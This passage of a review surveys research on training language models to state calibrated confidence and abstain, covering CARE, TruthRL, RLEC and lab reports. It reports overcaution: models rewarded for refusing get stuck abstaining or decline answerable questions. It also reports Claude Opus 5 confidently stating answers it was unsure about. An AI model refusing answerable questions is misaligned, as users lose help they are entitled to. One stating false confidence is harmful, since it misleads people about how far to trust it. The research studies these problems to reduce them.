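The reward doesn't always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tried it on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% through 437 training steps, while accuracy was between 69% and 81%. These runs had little tuning. A possible cause, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that this kind of training learns only from confidence values the model already produces. If a model says "95%" in every attempt at a question, those attempts give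 no evidence that "40%" would have earned a higher reward. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* avoided the problem by training the model through imitation to state the confidence that a probe had read from its activations. This reached an ECE of 0.031 on questions like those in the training set.

### Scores fine enough to use

A calibrated score can still be too coarse for a user who tolerates few errors. Suppose a model states 95% on half its answers, never goes higher, and gets 8% of those answers wrong. Its calibration is good, but no threshold can bring the error rate down to 5%, because any threshold accepts or rejects all the answers at 95% together. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found this kind of clustering on programming tasks even after calibration training, with right and wrong answers sharing the same few confidence values.

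Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called CARE, which rewards each score for its place among the scores of other answers. During training, CARE pools 384 answers to 12 questions and sorts them by stated confidence. It then finds the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping the error rate within a chosen limit. Each answer gets a reward whose size is

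|confidence − threshold|ᵏ

The reward is positive for right answers with confidence above the threshold and wrong answers with confidence below it, and negative otherwise. With a threshold of 50% and k = 2, the reward for a right answer is 0.04 at 70% confidence and -0.04 at 30%. CARE repeats this for several error limits and adds a reward for confidence values that few other answers share.

The next table compares CARE with Damani and colleagues' reward on the same Qwen2.5 model. Coverage is the largest share of questions the model could answer with an error rate of at most 5%.

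| Trained on | Tested on | Coverage: Damani's reward | Coverage: CARE | Accuracy: Damani's reward | Accuracy: CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.8% | 42.4% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Mathematics | Other subjects | 4.9% | 15.9% | 56.6% | 53.6% |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 34.7% | 74.7% | 86.1% | 87.6% |
| HotpotQA | Other subjects | 12.3% | 23.6% | 56.2% | 58.0% |

The two models were equally accurate on mathematics, so the whole difference in coverage comes from better confidence scores. This is some of the clearest evidence that training can separate wrong answers from right ones near the top of the confidence scale. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the thresholds were chosen using the test answers, and in practice one would have to set them beforehand.

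Results on a smaller Gemma 4 model were mixed. After training on mathematics, its coverage on mathematics rose from 0% to 0.7% at a 5% error limit and from 0% to 37.7% at a 10% limit. After training on HotpotQA, its coverage on other subjects fell from 7.8% to 5.0% at the 5% limit.

### Training models to abstain

Training can also reward the decision to answer or abstain, rather than adjust the confidence score. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. When abstaining and answering wrongly both got −1, abstention quickly fell to almost zero, because reward training compares several attempts at the same question and abstaining no longer scored better than a wrong answer.

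Rewarding refusals can also make a model refuse too often. Early in training, a model may respond to a hard question only with errors and refusals, so the reward always favours refusing. *KARL* (2026) found that a model can then get stuck abstaining needlessly before it has learned to answer, which lowers its accuracy.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a reward that checks answers against retrieved documents. The original model rarely abstained on PopQA, and 22.3% of its answers were right. The trained model declined 55.2% of the questions and got 40.2% of the others right. Training therefore cut wrong answers by nearly two-thirds, from about 78 to 27 per 100 questions, and right answers by about a fifth, from about 22 to 18.

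Such results may reflect better answers as well as better abstention. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with the formula

error rate among given answers = r ÷ c − G − D × (1 − c) ÷ c

where r is the original model's error rate and c is the new coverage. G is the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the new one declines 30, of which 24 would have been errors. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. If training also corrects 5 answers, the rate falls to 16%, but the extra gain has nothing to do with abstention.

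Zhang and colleagues applied this to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. When a model trained with the TruthRL reward declined a question, the original model would have been wrong 84.3% of the time. An outside threshold on how much the original model's repeated answers varied in meaning did about as well, at 84.6%, and the trained model's advantage came from answering better.

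They therefore trained models for accuracy alone and used a probe to filter their answers. The table shows average error rates among the answers given, with coverage matched within each row. R-Tuning teaches models to refuse by imitation, and UCPO is another kind of reward training.

| Abstention training | Trained to abstain | Original model with filter | Accuracy-trained model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
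| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The filtered model has only a small advantage over TruthRL, doing better in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL's reward. But a filter also lets its user choose the coverage, whereas changing TruthRL's reward for refusing from −0.5 to 0.5 moved its coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports instead that this reward gives direct control over the balance between accuracy and errors, so the effect probably depends on the model and the task. A drawback of the filter is that accuracy training often made the models' own confidence scores less informative, and the probe had to be retrained afterwards.

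*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for refusing to answer from question to question, using the model's several attempts at each one to estimate its confidence. This kept accuracy the same but beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 sets of questions.

### Training on comparisons of reasoning

Training on refusals may teach a model to recognise questions that look unanswerable without improving its judgement of its own reasoning. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to train that judgement directly. They give a model a problem, its correct answer and two attempted solutions, and train it to explain which attempt is more trustworthy. A larger model supplied about 70,000 such judgements. Some pairs matched a small model's correct attempt with a larger model's wrong one, so that model size would not reveal which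 attempt was better. The researchers then gave the model ordinary training on mathematics.

The models were tested on AbstentionBench without being told that they could abstain. In the table for models with 14 billion parameters, recall is how often the model abstained when it should have, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

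| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.2% | 45.2% | 92.8% | 60.8% |
| Standard, with about 80,000 worked solutions | 65.9% | 49.8% | 92.1% | 64.4% |
| Pairwise comparisons first | 69.4% | 51.8% | 92.5% | 66.4% |

Pairwise training improved both mathematics and abstention. But in the middle row, training on a similar number of ordinary worked solutions produced almost two-thirds of the gain in F1, so the comparisons account for a smaller part. In models with 4 billion parameters, the extra solutions led to better abstention than the comparisons did, with an F1 of 67.0% against 64.5%. Even the best 14-billion-parameter model here answered nearly half of the questions on which it should have abstained.

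Training directly on refusals gave a higher F1 than pairwise training but made the model decline many questions it could answer. Its accuracy on answerable questions was 76.7%, compared with 85.2% after pairwise training. With a prompt to abstain where appropriate, the accuracies were 68.1% and 84.0%. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't measure how many answerable questions the model gets right.

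### Training the decision to follow a threshold

Better stated confidence need not change a model's own decision to answer, as the results of Wang and colleagues for GPT-5-nano showed.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to decide whether to answer or abstain. The prompt states a target such as 80%, and the model must answer only if its chance of being right is above that target. The basic reward, proposed by Kalai and colleagues, penalizes wrong answers more heavily as the target rises. An earlier attempt to use this reward failed because the model behaved the same way whatever the target.

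He and colleagues trace the failure to a step in GRPO, the common form of reward training. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts at the same question, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts are refusals and half are errors. A refusal earns 0, and an error earns −1 with a target of 50% or −9 with a target of 90%. After the subtraction and division, the rewards become +1 and −1 in both cases, so the larger penalty doesn't change what the model learns. Only groups that also contain right answers preserve the difference, and these were rare.

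RLEC leaves out the division. Errors at high targets would then dominate training, so RLEC gradually shrinks the rewards for high targets. It multiplies all the rewards at a given target by the same positive number, so the best decision does not change.

Raising the target from 10% to 90% increased a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% across eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Mohamadi and colleagues got a much smaller change by putting penalties in the prompt, though on different tasks.

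A 30-billion-parameter version did better. Across all questions, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for Damani and colleagues' reward with an outside threshold. When neither model could abstain, RLEC was about as accurate as ordinary reward training (64.1% against 64.0%).

The model did poorly on obscure facts, which the pooled result obscures. On a version of SimpleQA, the larger model was right only 8% of the time when it had to answer. When it could decline, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, and it would have scored higher by declining every question. The training data covered mathematics and questions with supporting text, so the model may have learned to judge its reasoning better than its memory.

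### What the leading laboratories report

The laboratories publish more about abstention than about calibration. OpenAI compared a small reasoning version of GPT-5 with its predecessor, o4-mini. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* describes the newer model as designed to admit uncertainty much more often. On one test, it declined 52% of questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Incentives Drive AI Hallucinations, Calls for Scoreboard Overhaul*. This implies that right answers fell only from 24% to 22%, which is close to the ideal of replacing only wrong answers with refusals.

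Anthropic made honesty and fewer hallucinations central aims in training Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the company's report on the model. The summary also reports that the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty.

Not all later releases continued in that direction. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, gives more right and more wrong answers, and has a slightly lower net score. Artificial Analysis found nearly the same pattern between Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. These comparisons can't show what any one method achieved, because the models differ in much more than their training for honesty.

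Anthropic describes a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. A model that does this needs training to report its uncertainty, and more knowledge alone would not correct the problem.
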